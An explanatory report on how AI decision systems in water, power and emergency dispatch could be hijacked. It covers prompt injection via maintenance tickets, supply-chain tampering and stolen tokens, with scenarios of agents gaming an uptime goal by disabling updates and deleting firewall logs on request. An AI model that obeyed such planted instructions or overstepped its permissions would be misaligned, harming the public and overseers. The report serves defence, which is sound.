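# Hijacked AI decision systems in critical public functions: how they cause rapid damage and how to secure them

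## What hijacking an AI decision system means

An AI decision system is software that uses a learned model to monitor a process and recommend or make decisions about it. Utilities, transport operators and emergency services have begun to use such software in critical public functions. These are services, such as water, power or emergency dispatch, whose interruption or misdirection quickly endangers many people. Hijacking, or takeover, means that an attacker gains control, by any route, over what the system outputs or does. Control over a single output can be enough, for example if it lets the attacker keep one alarm from sounding or change one chemical dose. Legal definitions of "AI" and "critical infrastructure" vary by country.

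### What the systems do, and how far their use has spread

Some of the best-documented cases are in water treatment. *Development and Deployment of Data-driven Optimization Models in Full Scale Wastewater Treatment Plants* (Martinez, Registe and Rickermann, 2025) described 15 machine-learning models that the engineering company Jacobs had deployed at wastewater and drinking-water plants since April 2022. Each model uses the current water quality to calculate a setting, such as the dose of sodium hypochlorite, a disinfectant. Operators decide whether to use it, and they carried out 54% of all recommendations. Jacobs sells the service and employs the lead author, so the paper's claims about savings warrant more caution than its report that the models were deployed.

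Tools that adjust the process themselves seem to be at an earlier stage, and the evidence for them comes from the companies that sell them. Eastern Municipal Water District in California piloted a system that continuously retunes its aeration basin controllers, according to Rockwell Automation's *EMWD Uses Technology to Meet Sustainability Goals*. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a learning agent, launched in 2026, that tunes dosing, pumping and aeration in real time while operators keep manual control. Gadget's *Water management needs AI* quotes an estimate by the equipment maker Xylem that around 15% of large water utilities use AI. A 31-month research project announced in March 2026 will pilot AI guidance for operators at two US utilities, according to Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater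 operations*.

GridOptions is a tool that proposes ways to relieve congested power lines, since congestion can set off cascading failures and end in a large blackout. It runs in the control room of a transmission system operator, the company that manages a high-voltage grid. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and shows several plans with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and the operators choose one and carry it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI-based decision aids in any such control room and says this kind of use is still at an early stage.

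Emergency dispatch centres have started using AI for non-emergency calls. In Sparks, Nevada, an AI assistant answers every call to the police department's non-emergency number, handles routine questions itself and passes potentially life-threatening calls to a 911 dispatcher. Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls* reports that the assistant dealt with about 1,500 calls in its first two weeks, a quarter of the non-emergency traffic. San Diego County launched a similar service in March 2026, and its dispatchers still answer all 911 calls (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*).

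It is hard to tell how many 911 centres already let software route calls. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, put the share of centres "using, piloting or evaluating" AI at 42%, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure counts centres that are only looking at products together with those where software already routes calls. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos, a police chief, described the existing pilots as limited in scope.

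Air traffic is the least documented of the four. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a system in which human controllers bear ultimate responsibility for safety and automated support tools are spreading. Most of the AI applications they cite are studies. One concrete use is flow management, where software distributes flights and controllers' assignments across airspace up to seven days ahead, which gives people time to review each proposal.

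### From the sensor to the office network

Most of these systems read from or write to operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The basic unit of OT is a control loop. In a water treatment plant, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water leaving the plant. A controller, usually a small rugged computer, compares the reading with a set-point, the value the operators want, and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump until the two match. The loop doesn't check whether the set-point is sensible or the reading is accurate, so anyone who can change either one can change the chlorine dose without altering the controller's program.

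Engineers commonly sort the equipment around such loops with the Purdue model, which ranks devices and networks from the machinery up to the office. The table below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The table includes both established and potential uses of AI.

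| Purdue level | What sits there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or help maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, operators' screens | Models that flag early signs of equipment trouble |
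| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings) and other site-wide software | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: office and business networks | Ordinary business IT | Language models, agents, analysis of exported OT data |

Predictive models, which calculate a number or a category from measurements, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which produce text in response to text, typically work at levels 4 and 5. So do agents, AI systems that choose steps and carry them out through software tools.

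The layers are less separate in practice than in the table. Jacobs runs its dosing models on a cloud platform, and Martinez and colleagues describe the link from each plant as one-way, which stops the cloud software from writing to a controller. But in Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, two Jacobs engineers explain that recommendations can reach operators as notifications on a phone or tablet. An operator who accepts one applies it at the plant by hand, so the cloud software can still affect the plant despite the one-way link.

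### An example utility

A fictional regional water utility supplies 300,000 people from one treatment works, through pumping stations that fill a few storage reservoirs. It uses three AI components.

An anomaly detector at level 3 reads flows, pressures, reservoir levels and chlorine concentrations from the historian and raises an alarm when the pattern is abnormal, but it changes nothing in the plant.

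Each evening, a second model, also at level 3, proposes which pumps should run in each hour of the next day to keep the reservoirs full at the lowest energy cost. The duty operator accepts or alters the schedule. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a learning method for scheduling pumps that is restricted to safe actions, because machine learning can perform badly in the worst case.

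The third component is a language-model agent on the office network. It reads the maintenance tickets that staff and contractors write, and it can submit set-point changes to the SCADA server. If a ticket mentions a leaking valve, the agent may lower the pressure on that stretch of pipe until a crew arrives. The server carries out these changes as if an operator had typed them. The utility granted this access because it saved the control room time, although official advice is against it. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by six agencies led by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), recommends limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

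### Informing, recommending and acting

The three components differ in authority, meaning what happens between the software's output and a change in the physical process. The detector informs, the scheduling model recommends and the agent acts. Leyli-abadi and colleagues use a similar scale, from full human control with AI assistance through joint decision-making to full AI-based control, and place GridOptions at the human end. An attacker can do harm at every point on this scale.

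An attacker can cause harm by hijacking a system that only informs operators, even though it cannot move a valve, because operators take the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss critical safety information if the AI misses it. Suppose an attacker makes the example utility's detector treat falling chlorine as normal. The water is unaffected at first. But when the dosing pump fails, or the attacker stops it by some other means, the control room does not get the warning it relies on, and the fault continues until a customer or a laboratory notices. An attacker can also trigger a flood of false alarms, which distracts operators, can lead them to shut down healthy equipment, and teaches them to ignore the next alarm.

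When an AI system recommends actions, an attacker needs a person to accept the recommendation. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an electricity grid operator uses an AI assistant that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The person on duty is short of time, tired of alarms and missing some of the facts, and accepts the action because it looks consistent with procedure. Other tools may then reuse the same false information, which delays containment.

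Operators vary in how often they follow recommendations. The Jacobs engineers write in Wastewater Digest that operators at a plant in Pima County, Arizona, follow the recommended chlorine doses nearly 100% of the time, while operators in Woonsocket, Rhode Island, at first followed advice on another chemical only about 40% of the time. These rates come from normal operation, so they don't measure how many harmful recommendations the same people would catch. Operators would probably notice an absurd dose but might miss one that was slightly too low on every shift. At a plant in Wilmington, Delaware, the laboratory results for bacteria that could reveal the error take one to three days to arrive.

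When an AI system can act directly, no person has to agree before its decision takes effect. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and some processes leave little time to correct them. In the example utility, a hijacked agent could lower a pressure set-point at three in the morning. It would make the change under its own trusted identity, and ASD's ACSC points out that such actions leave audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection.

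An AI system can act without controlling machinery. The call assistants in Sparks and San Diego County, for example, affect where a caller ends up. The commander of the San Diego centre wanted a tool that could recognise when a call belongs in the emergency queue, according to Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*. An attacker who controlled that step could send a person with chest pain to a records desk. The harm would fall on people who dial the non-emergency number in an emergency, because 911 calls do not pass through the assistant.

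### The four routes to a takeover

Attackers can reach an AI decision system in four main ways.

- Stolen or excessive access: the attacker obtains a password, key or token that the system or its administrators use, or exploits permissions wider than the task needs.
- Falsified inputs: the attacker alters the measurements or other data that the system reads, so that a sound model draws a wrong conclusion (false data injection is the form of this that targets measurements).
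- Corrupted models or suppliers: the attacker tampers with the training data, the model itself, an update or a third-party component before it reaches the operator.
- Hidden instructions: the attacker places commands in text that a language model reads, such as an email or a maintenance ticket, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes (prompt injection).

Only the last of these routes depends on a language model. Instructions written in a ticket cannot affect the example utility's anomaly detector, but false readings can stop it from detecting anomalies. The agent is vulnerable to all four. An attack may combine several routes, for example when an intruder uses a supplier's stolen password to plant instructions in a technical notice.

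An attack through a supplier can usually affect more organisations than an attack by the other routes. Thapa and colleagues include data sources, model weights, software libraries, cloud services and update channels in the AI supply chain, and note that a compromise there can expose otherwise independent organisations at once. Security engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault or compromise affects many sites because they share a component.

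### Errors, AI-assisted attacks and agents that overstep

If one of the example utility's reservoirs runs nearly empty overnight, hijacking is one possible cause. An attacker may have falsified the level readings to show a full reservoir, which led the scheduling model to leave the pumps off. Several other causes that involve no takeover would look much the same from the control room.

The model may simply have been wrong. CISA lists drift, a loss of accuracy when conditions move away from the training data, and hallucination, in which an AI system fabricates a plausible but false answer. A heatwave unlike any in the utility's records could lead to a bad schedule without anyone intending it. Retraining the model may fix such an error, but it won't fix a hijacking, because the attacker still has access and can choose when to strike again, perhaps on a night when a large fire is drawing on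 the same reservoir.

Thapa and colleagues separate attacks that use AI from attacks on AI. A criminal might have a chatbot write an email that tricks an operator into giving up a password, then log in to the SCADA server and stop the pumps directly. AI helped that attack, but nobody hijacked the utility's AI decision systems. It would be a hijacking if the criminal used the password to steer the utility's AI agent.

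Hijacking is hardest to distinguish from cases where an agent exceeds its task with no attacker present. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require reboots. This is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. In another example from the same guidance, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. Both agents weaken their organisation's defences, but only the second is hijacked, because a person without the authority to delete the logs used the agent to do it. Investigators therefore need to look for a badly stated goal in the first case and for the person responsible in the second. The distinction matters less for prevention,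 because neither agent could have done the damage without permissions that its task did not require.

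## How fast a hijacked system can do damage

Anyone securing an AI decision system should first estimate time to harm and response time. Time to harm runs from the first wrong action to serious damage. Response time is how long people need to detect a takeover, decide what to do and stop its effects. If response time is longer, people will be too late to prevent the damage, so the system needs automatic limits that the AI cannot override.

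Both durations are properties of a particular action, not of the whole system, so each action needs its own estimates. The example utility's agent may be able to change twenty set-points. A wrong value at one of them might cut off a hospital within minutes, while a wrong value at another might only waste electricity for a week.

Detection is only one part of response time. Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, measure response time from the start of the unsafe behaviour until someone confirms that the danger is contained. After an alarm, staff have to check that it is real, work out what it means, pass it to someone with the authority to decide, and carry out the decision. An alarm raised within a second achieves little if the duty operator then needs forty minutes to verify it. Research on AI security, however, mostly measures how accurate or fast the detector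 is.

The estimate should also assume bad conditions. An attacker can wait for a public holiday or an hour when only one person is running the control room, so the average response time is too optimistic.

### Estimating the damage

A rough estimate of the damage needs three numbers:

damage = harm per site per hour × number of sites × response time in hours

A site is a plant, control room or other place where the hijacked system has an effect. The unit of harm depends on the service and might be a patient who waits too long or a person without water.

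The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate from the first wrong action. This is roughly true of a system that makes many separate decisions, such as one that sorts emergency calls. With a reservoir, nobody suffers until the stored water runs out, so the calculation should count only the hours after that point. The formula is least useful for a power grid, where a disturbance may do almost nothing below some threshold but black out a region above it.

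### A power grid: less than two seconds

A grid's frequency, 50 Hz in Europe, stays steady only while generation matches demand. When generation suddenly falls short, the spinning generators make up the difference from their own energy of motion. They slow down, and the frequency falls with them. The initial rate of the fall is:

rate of frequency change = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and S is the combined rated power of the running generators. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply their full rated power, so the stored energy is H × S. The 2 appears because this energy depends on the square of their speed.

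Suppose the shortfall is 10% of S and H is 4 seconds. The frequency then falls at 50 × 0.1 / (2 × 4) = 0.625 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz after 1.6 seconds, if no reserve acts before then. At about that level, automatic equipment in continental Europe starts disconnecting customers to save the rest of the system. If H were 2 seconds, the same fall would take 0.8 seconds. Inertia tends to decline as wind and solar power replace conventional generators, because most wind turbines and all solar panels connect to the grid through electronics that add little or no inertia.

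The example describes a severe event. On a grid with 30 gigawatts of running generators, an attacker would have to remove 3 gigawatts at once, which is more than most single power stations produce. Batteries and generator controls also slow the fall by reacting automatically within seconds. GridOptions could not cause such an event by itself because operators carry out its plans. The danger would come from a system with direct control over many batteries, generators or large loads.

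No operator can respond in 1.6 seconds, which is why grids have long relied on automatic reserves and protective relays. Anyone assessing an AI system on a grid therefore needs to find out whether it can influence those protections. If it decides how much reserve to hold, an attacker could make it hold too little and then wait for an ordinary power station fault. Operators would have hours to correct the shortfall before the damage occurred, but only if they noticed it.

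### A reservoir: six hours

One of the example utility's reservoirs holds 6,000 cubic metres, and the 100,000 people it supplies use 1,000 cubic metres an hour. An attacker falsifies the data behind the pump schedule, and the duty operator accepts the schedule. The pumps stay off, and the reservoir is empty after six hours.

Six hours is enough time for people to act if they know about the problem. Suppose an alarm sounds when half the water is gone, after three hours, and the operator takes another hour to find the cause and restart the pumps. The response time is four hours, and customers notice nothing. But if the attacker has also falsified the level reading, operators see a full reservoir and no alarm sounds. The first warning is a call from someone whose tap has run dry. If restoring the supply takes two more hours, the response time is eight hours and 100,000 people go without water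 for two of them, a total of 200,000 person-hours. The same attack on three such reservoirs would cause 600,000 person-hours without water.

The six-hour estimate also depends on a full reservoir and average demand. A half-full reservoir lasts three hours at average demand, and a full one lasts four if morning demand rises to 1,500 cubic metres an hour. Homes on high ground may lose pressure earlier, and a fire crew may need water that is no longer there. The utility should use the shortest of these times in its comparison.

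When a water plant adds the wrong chemical dose, the reservoir delays the harm because badly treated water takes time to reach customers. But the reservoir still holds that water after operators correct the dose, and they may have to flush it out. Response time in this case ends when the water is safe, which can be long after operators switch off the AI system.

### Emergency dispatch: many sites at once

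Suppose that an emergency control room uses software to rank calls by urgency, and an attacker makes it place six urgent patients an hour in the slow queue, where they wait too long. The non-emergency assistants in Sparks and San Diego County do not rank calls in this way. If the attacker had altered a model that one supplier provided to 20 such control rooms, 120 patients would wait too long in the first hour.

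| Response time | Patients delayed, 1 control room | Patients delayed, 20 control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 20 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 120 |
| 3 hours | 18 | 360 |

A person in cardiac arrest can die within minutes, so even in a single control room, delays could harm some patients before anyone could realistically respond to the hijacking.

The 20 control rooms have suffered a common-mode failure, which multiplies the damage and can also weaken the response. A control room in trouble can normally pass calls to a neighbour, but here the neighbour's software makes the same mistakes. Staff in each room also see only a few odd cases an hour and may put them down to chance. Someone would have to compare several rooms to see the pattern.

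In September 2025, a faulty firewall upgrade at the Australian telephone company Optus caused about 600 emergency calls to fail over some 13 hours. At least four people died after they or someone with them had tried to call. No AI was involved, but the failure gives an idea of the scale of harm a hijacked system could cause. A patient whom such a system puts in the wrong queue may also be less likely to try another way of getting help than a caller who cannot get through, because the patient believes that help is coming.

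### Four fast failures without a hijacked AI system

These estimates can be checked against several accidents and one attack. In each, a wrong action spread through automated systems faster than people could undo its effects, though none involved a hijacked AI decision system.

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through about 45 minutes of unwanted trading, or roughly $10 million a minute. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order sanctioning the firm, explains the cause. A technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers that sent orders to the market. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting intended for the new software switched it on. The old function no longer recognised when it had completed an order, so it kept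 buying and selling, and turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades.

Knight's staff could have noticed the fault before it cost anything. An internal system began sending emails about the error at about 8:01 a.m. and had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, which stopped no orders because Knight had not connected it to an automatic control. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, but this activated the old function on those servers as well.

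The Knight case is strong evidence for automatic limits, because the damage happened even though people were watching and a suitable limit had been set but not enforced. It is weaker evidence about attackers. Knight's software failed conspicuously, while an attacker could keep each wrong action small enough to stay under a limit.

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, an attacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injured president, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). US markets plunged within three minutes, Daily Maverick reported. Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* quotes Reuters data that put the temporary loss in the S&P 500 share index at $136.5 billion. The Associated Press (2013) reported that it published a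 denial at 1:12 p.m., and prices recovered. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets.

The response took five minutes, which is quick by most standards, but the market had already fallen. The attacker had no access to any exchange or trading firm and needed only to control a source that traders and their software relied on. US prosecutors later attributed a takeover matching this one to a member of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, although the Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* does not name the news organisation. Some traders blamed automated trading, but that was their opinion, not a regulator's finding, so its contribution is less certain. The market corrected itself once the truth was known, but the harm from a delayed ambulance or an overdosed water supply would not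 reverse itself.

In Hawaii, people detected the error almost immediately but took much longer to correct it. On 13 January 2018 an officer at the state's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile alert to phones, televisions and radios. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a preliminary timeline:

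- 8:07 a.m.: the officer sends the alert. The software asks for confirmation, but the procedure requires no second person.
- 8:08: the officer's own phone sounds the alert, and the control room learns that it has gone out.
- 8:12: the agency cancels further transmission. This does not remove the message from phones or tell anyone that it was false.
- 8:20: the agency posts a correction on social media.
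- 8:27: staff meet to discuss how to send a correction through the alert systems.
- 8:45: the correction goes out, 38 minutes after the false alert.

Detecting the false alert took only one of the 38 minutes. The agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert, so its staff had to choose a message type, call a federal agency to check that choice and write the text during the emergency. *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the FCC's final account, also places the first public correction 13 minutes after the alert. The agency later prepared a correction template and began requiring two officers to approve every alert.

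The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said the same day that the cause was human error, not a computer attack. This probably made the response easier than it would be after a takeover, because the staff still controlled the alert software and could trust it to send the correction. If an attacker had controlled it, the staff would have needed another way to reach the public, and the public would have had less reason to believe them.

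A fault in one shared component can spread widely. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to look for the effects on US hospitals, and found disruptions at internet addresses belonging to 759 hospitals and in nearly 1,100 separate services. The researchers classed 58.5% of these services as non-clinical or could not categorise them, and the figures do not measure how many patients were harmed.

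The fault reached all the hospitals without relying on connections between them. Withdrawing the update was not enough to restore the service, because computers that had crashed could not restart properly. The failure was easier to handle than a hijacking in one respect, because a crashed computer is obvious and staff stop relying on it. A hijacked model might continue to produce normal-looking recommendations at hundreds of sites, leaving more time for the damage to grow.

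### No documented hijacking with rapid harm

The sources consulted document no case in which an attacker hijacked an AI decision system in a critical public function and caused rapid harm, so the estimates above rest on physics, arithmetic and comparisons with other failures. This absence is only partly reassuring, because AI systems with direct control over public services are still uncommon and investigators may mistake a takeover for an ordinary model error.

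Research on how such harm would spread is also thin. In their review of August 2026, Thapa and colleagues retained 226 sources and classified each under one or more subjects. Only 23 dealt with the spread of AI failures from one system to another, compared with 157 on the new capabilities that AI gives attackers and defenders. These counts measure research coverage, not how often incidents occur, but they mean that claims about cascades between services have little evidence behind them. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence sparse and attribute this partly to the difficulty of observing such cascades.

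### Are exposed controllers an easier target?

An attacker who can reach a pump's controller over the internet doesn't need to hijack an AI system first. One objection to worrying about hijacked AI is therefore that utilities are preparing for an exotic attack while leaving a simple one open. Two reports from 2026 support this objection.

The first is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which the US National Security Agency and four other federal agencies issued in August 2026. It concerns programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which directly control pumps and valves. Attackers were using internet scanning services to find Siemens controllers with outdated software or weak protection. They then used scripts written with AI, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, that could read and change the controllers' memory and programs. The agencies warn that owners may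 not know their controllers are exposed if a contractor set up the remote access.

The agencies describe this activity as reconnaissance and preparation and do not report physical damage from it. Two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states had reported intrusions aimed at controllers, allegedly by Iranian hackers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*).

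The second report concerns the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico. In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into its office network and used Anthropic's Claude, a commercial AI model, to do much of the technical work. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, draws on more than 350 files recovered from the wider campaign. It describes how Claude found a server that linked the office network to industrial equipment, identified it as an important target and tried a long list of passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial equipment.

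In both reports, attackers used AI as a tool against ordinary computers rather than hijacking an AI decision system. They relied on familiar weaknesses such as exposed equipment and poor passwords. Dragos found that the model offered no new techniques for attacking industrial systems. It mainly saved time, identifying the link to the industrial equipment within hours of gaining access to the office network. Defenders therefore have less time to find an intruder before the first attempted attack on the industrial equipment.

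The objection is right that many utilities should secure controllers that anyone can reach over the internet before they secure an AI system that only makes recommendations to a careful operator. But an AI system can create risks that remain after the controllers are secure.

An attacker can enter through the content an AI system reads. In Monterrey, the intruder was already on the office network but could not get past a password. At the example utility, the same intruder could write a maintenance ticket. The agent that reads the tickets already has permission to change set-points, so the intruder would not need the SCADA server's password. A dishonest contractor who can submit tickets would not even need to break into the network. The false tweet worked in a similar way, because others trusted the information in it.

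Shared models can also help an attack spread quickly. To misuse exposed controllers, an attacker has to find and reach each one, although scripts make this faster. If the attacker alters a supplier's model instead, the supplier's own updates can distribute it, and they may also reach utilities whose controllers are well protected. Other software carries this risk too, as the CrowdStrike failure showed, but adding an AI component from a widely used supplier gives a utility one more such dependency, possibly one that is hard to inspect.

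AI can also connect systems more tightly, though this risk has the least evidence of the three. Before the example utility introduced its agent, a person read each ticket, decided whether it justified a change in pressure and entered the new value. This took time but gave them a chance to notice a mistake. Thapa and colleagues describe a longer chain on a power grid, in which a manipulated demand forecast leads to wrong instructions to generators, protective relays react and the outage spreads to other systems. They argue that failures can take hours to spread through physical connections, while a chain of automated decisions could leave people little time to intervene.

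Comparing time to harm with response time is useful whether a command comes from a hijacked agent or from an intruder at the controller. If lowering a pressure set-point can cut off a hospital in ten minutes and the control room needs thirty to respond, the hospital is at risk either way. An automatic limit helps in both cases only if it sits in equipment that neither the agent nor the intruder can change.

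## Deciding what the AI system is allowed to do

An attacker who takes over an AI system gains whatever authority its operator gave it, so the operator should decide what the system may do before choosing any other protection. That decision should follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. To apply it, the operator first asks whether the task needs AI at all, then lists every action the system could take, sorts those actions by how quickly they could cause harm and how easily staff could undo them, and grants a right to read, recommend or act for each one.

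### Does the task need AI?

CISA advises operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before they consider AI. It says they should compare security, performance, complexity, cost and safety, and ask whether they can maintain the system. In its guidance, a fictional operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. But it never checks whether a fixed service schedule or a simple vibration alarm could meet those targets, even though CISA advises that comparison.

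For agents, ASD's ACSC adds the option of reducing or dropping the repetitive task itself. The example utility could replace its free-text maintenance tickets with a form that asks for the pipe section and the size of the leak. Ordinary software could then look up the right pressure and prepare the change. If the utility keeps the agent because many contractors email their reports and won't use a form, it now knows that it needs a language model to understand the reports, which doesn't require access to the SCADA server.

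### Listing and sorting the actions

The list should come from the system's actual permissions, because an attacker can use all of them. The utility introduced its agent to lower the pressure near leaks, but the agent's account can change twenty set-points. Suppose these include the chlorine dose and the thresholds at which alarms sound. The utility would miss both if it based the list on the supplier's description of the product.

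The table shows part of the result. The times are illustrative and assume bad conditions. Once the control room notices a problem, it needs about 30 minutes to respond.

| Action | Component | Time to harm | Can staff undo it? | Right granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag abnormal readings | Anomaly detector | None directly, but a missed alarm hides other faults | Yes, if they check the readings themselves | Read |
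| Set the next day's pump schedule | Scheduling model | 3 hours, from a half-full reservoir | Yes, until the reservoir is empty | Recommend |
| Sort tickets by urgency | Agent | About a day, because staff take reports of burst pipes by phone | Yes | Act |
| Lower the pressure in a residential street | Agent | 2 hours | Mostly, but dirty groundwater can enter a leaking pipe | Recommend |
| Lower the pressure on the hospital's main | Agent | 10 minutes | Not in time | None |
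| Change the chlorine dose | Agent | Several hours | Not fully, because they may have to flush out the treated water | None |
| Change an alarm threshold | Agent | None directly, but staff notice other faults later | Yes, once they notice | None |

The utility lets a system act only if staff could notice a wrong action and fully undo it before it caused serious harm. It lets the system recommend an action if a person has time to check it first, and leaves everything else to the operators.

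Sorting by time alone would have given the wrong answer for chlorine, because the harm is slow but hard to undo. Changing an alarm threshold harms nobody by itself, but it lengthens the response time for other faults, so the utility should also look for combinations, such as a raised alarm threshold followed by a bad pump schedule.

ASD's ACSC similarly recommends that operators classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the agent could make it classify a dangerous action as harmless.

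The utility can grant these rights in stages. ASD's ACSC recommends giving an agent little access at first and adding more only as evaluations support it. The utility might let the agent draft pressure changes for one district for three months while operators keep writing their own, and then compare the two. The comparison would show how often the agent makes mistakes in normal work, but it would show much less about how the agent behaves under attack, because nobody would be trying to mislead it.

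Permissions also tend to grow after deployment, as staff connect more tools or add set-points. The utility should repeat the exercise whenever that happens, and the agent should not be able to change its own permissions.

### How attackers borrow a system's authority

A program that uses its own permissions to act for other people can become what security engineers call a confused deputy. This happens when it carries out a request without checking whether the person or tool that sent it was allowed to. An attacker who can send the program requests can then misuse its permissions without having a powerful account.

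Guidance published by ASD's ACSC and its partners in May 2026 gives the example of a fictional procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and, through carefully worded requests, gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not have done. The logs show a trusted agent at work, so no alert goes off.

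The example utility has the same weakness, because filing a ticket gives a contractor some of an operator's power over the pressure. The contractor might be able to use that power just by falsely reporting a leak, without hiding instructions for the language model in the ticket.

In another scenario in the guidance, a system checks permissions only at start-up. A company uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account details. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing the component's permissions, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on the stored approval, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check. The company has also failed to separate its agents properly, so the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and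 refunds.

An AI system can also gain powers that nobody granted it when other AI systems trust its output. Suppose the utility's scheduling model uses the agent's list of closed pipes without checking it. An attacker who controlled the agent could distort the pump schedule by adding a false closure to the list, even though the agent is not permitted to control the pumps. The list of an agent's possible actions should therefore include what other systems do with its output.

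### Stolen credentials: the Salesloft Drift case

An attacker who steals a system's credentials doesn't need to deceive the system. In August 2025 an intruder stole credentials on a large scale through Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft used by sales teams. Customers had connected Drift to other services, such as the customer database Salesforce, with OAuth tokens. An OAuth token is a string of characters that lets one program use another service without a password. Unless the service adds further checks, anyone who has the token can use it.

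According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August the intruder exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and access keys to further systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, and they advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

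Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The number with confirmed losses is less clear. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reported that nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed their involvement.

The intruder used the access that customers had given to the chat agent. The accounts of the thefts do not describe the intruder steering the agent itself, so this was not a hijacking of an AI decision system. But if the example utility's agent ran on a supplier's cloud platform and stored its token for the SCADA server there, a similar theft could let an attacker change set-points directly.

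Zscaler, a security company that was among the targets, had stopped using Drift in July but planned to retire its token only at the end of August, to make sure that nothing still depended on it. The token therefore still worked when the thefts began, and the intruder took customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. Zscaler received its first alert a week after the thefts had ended. Okta, another target, which sells identity software, had set its Salesforce account to accept the token only from approved internet addresses, so the intruder's attempt to connect from elsewhere failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the single most important control. That is the company's own account, but the restriction is a Salesforce feature, not an Okta product.

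Customers could do little to check how Salesloft protected their tokens. Zscaler's security chief told CyberScoop that Drift had passed the company's security questionnaire. In September 2025, CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were in the cloud environment.

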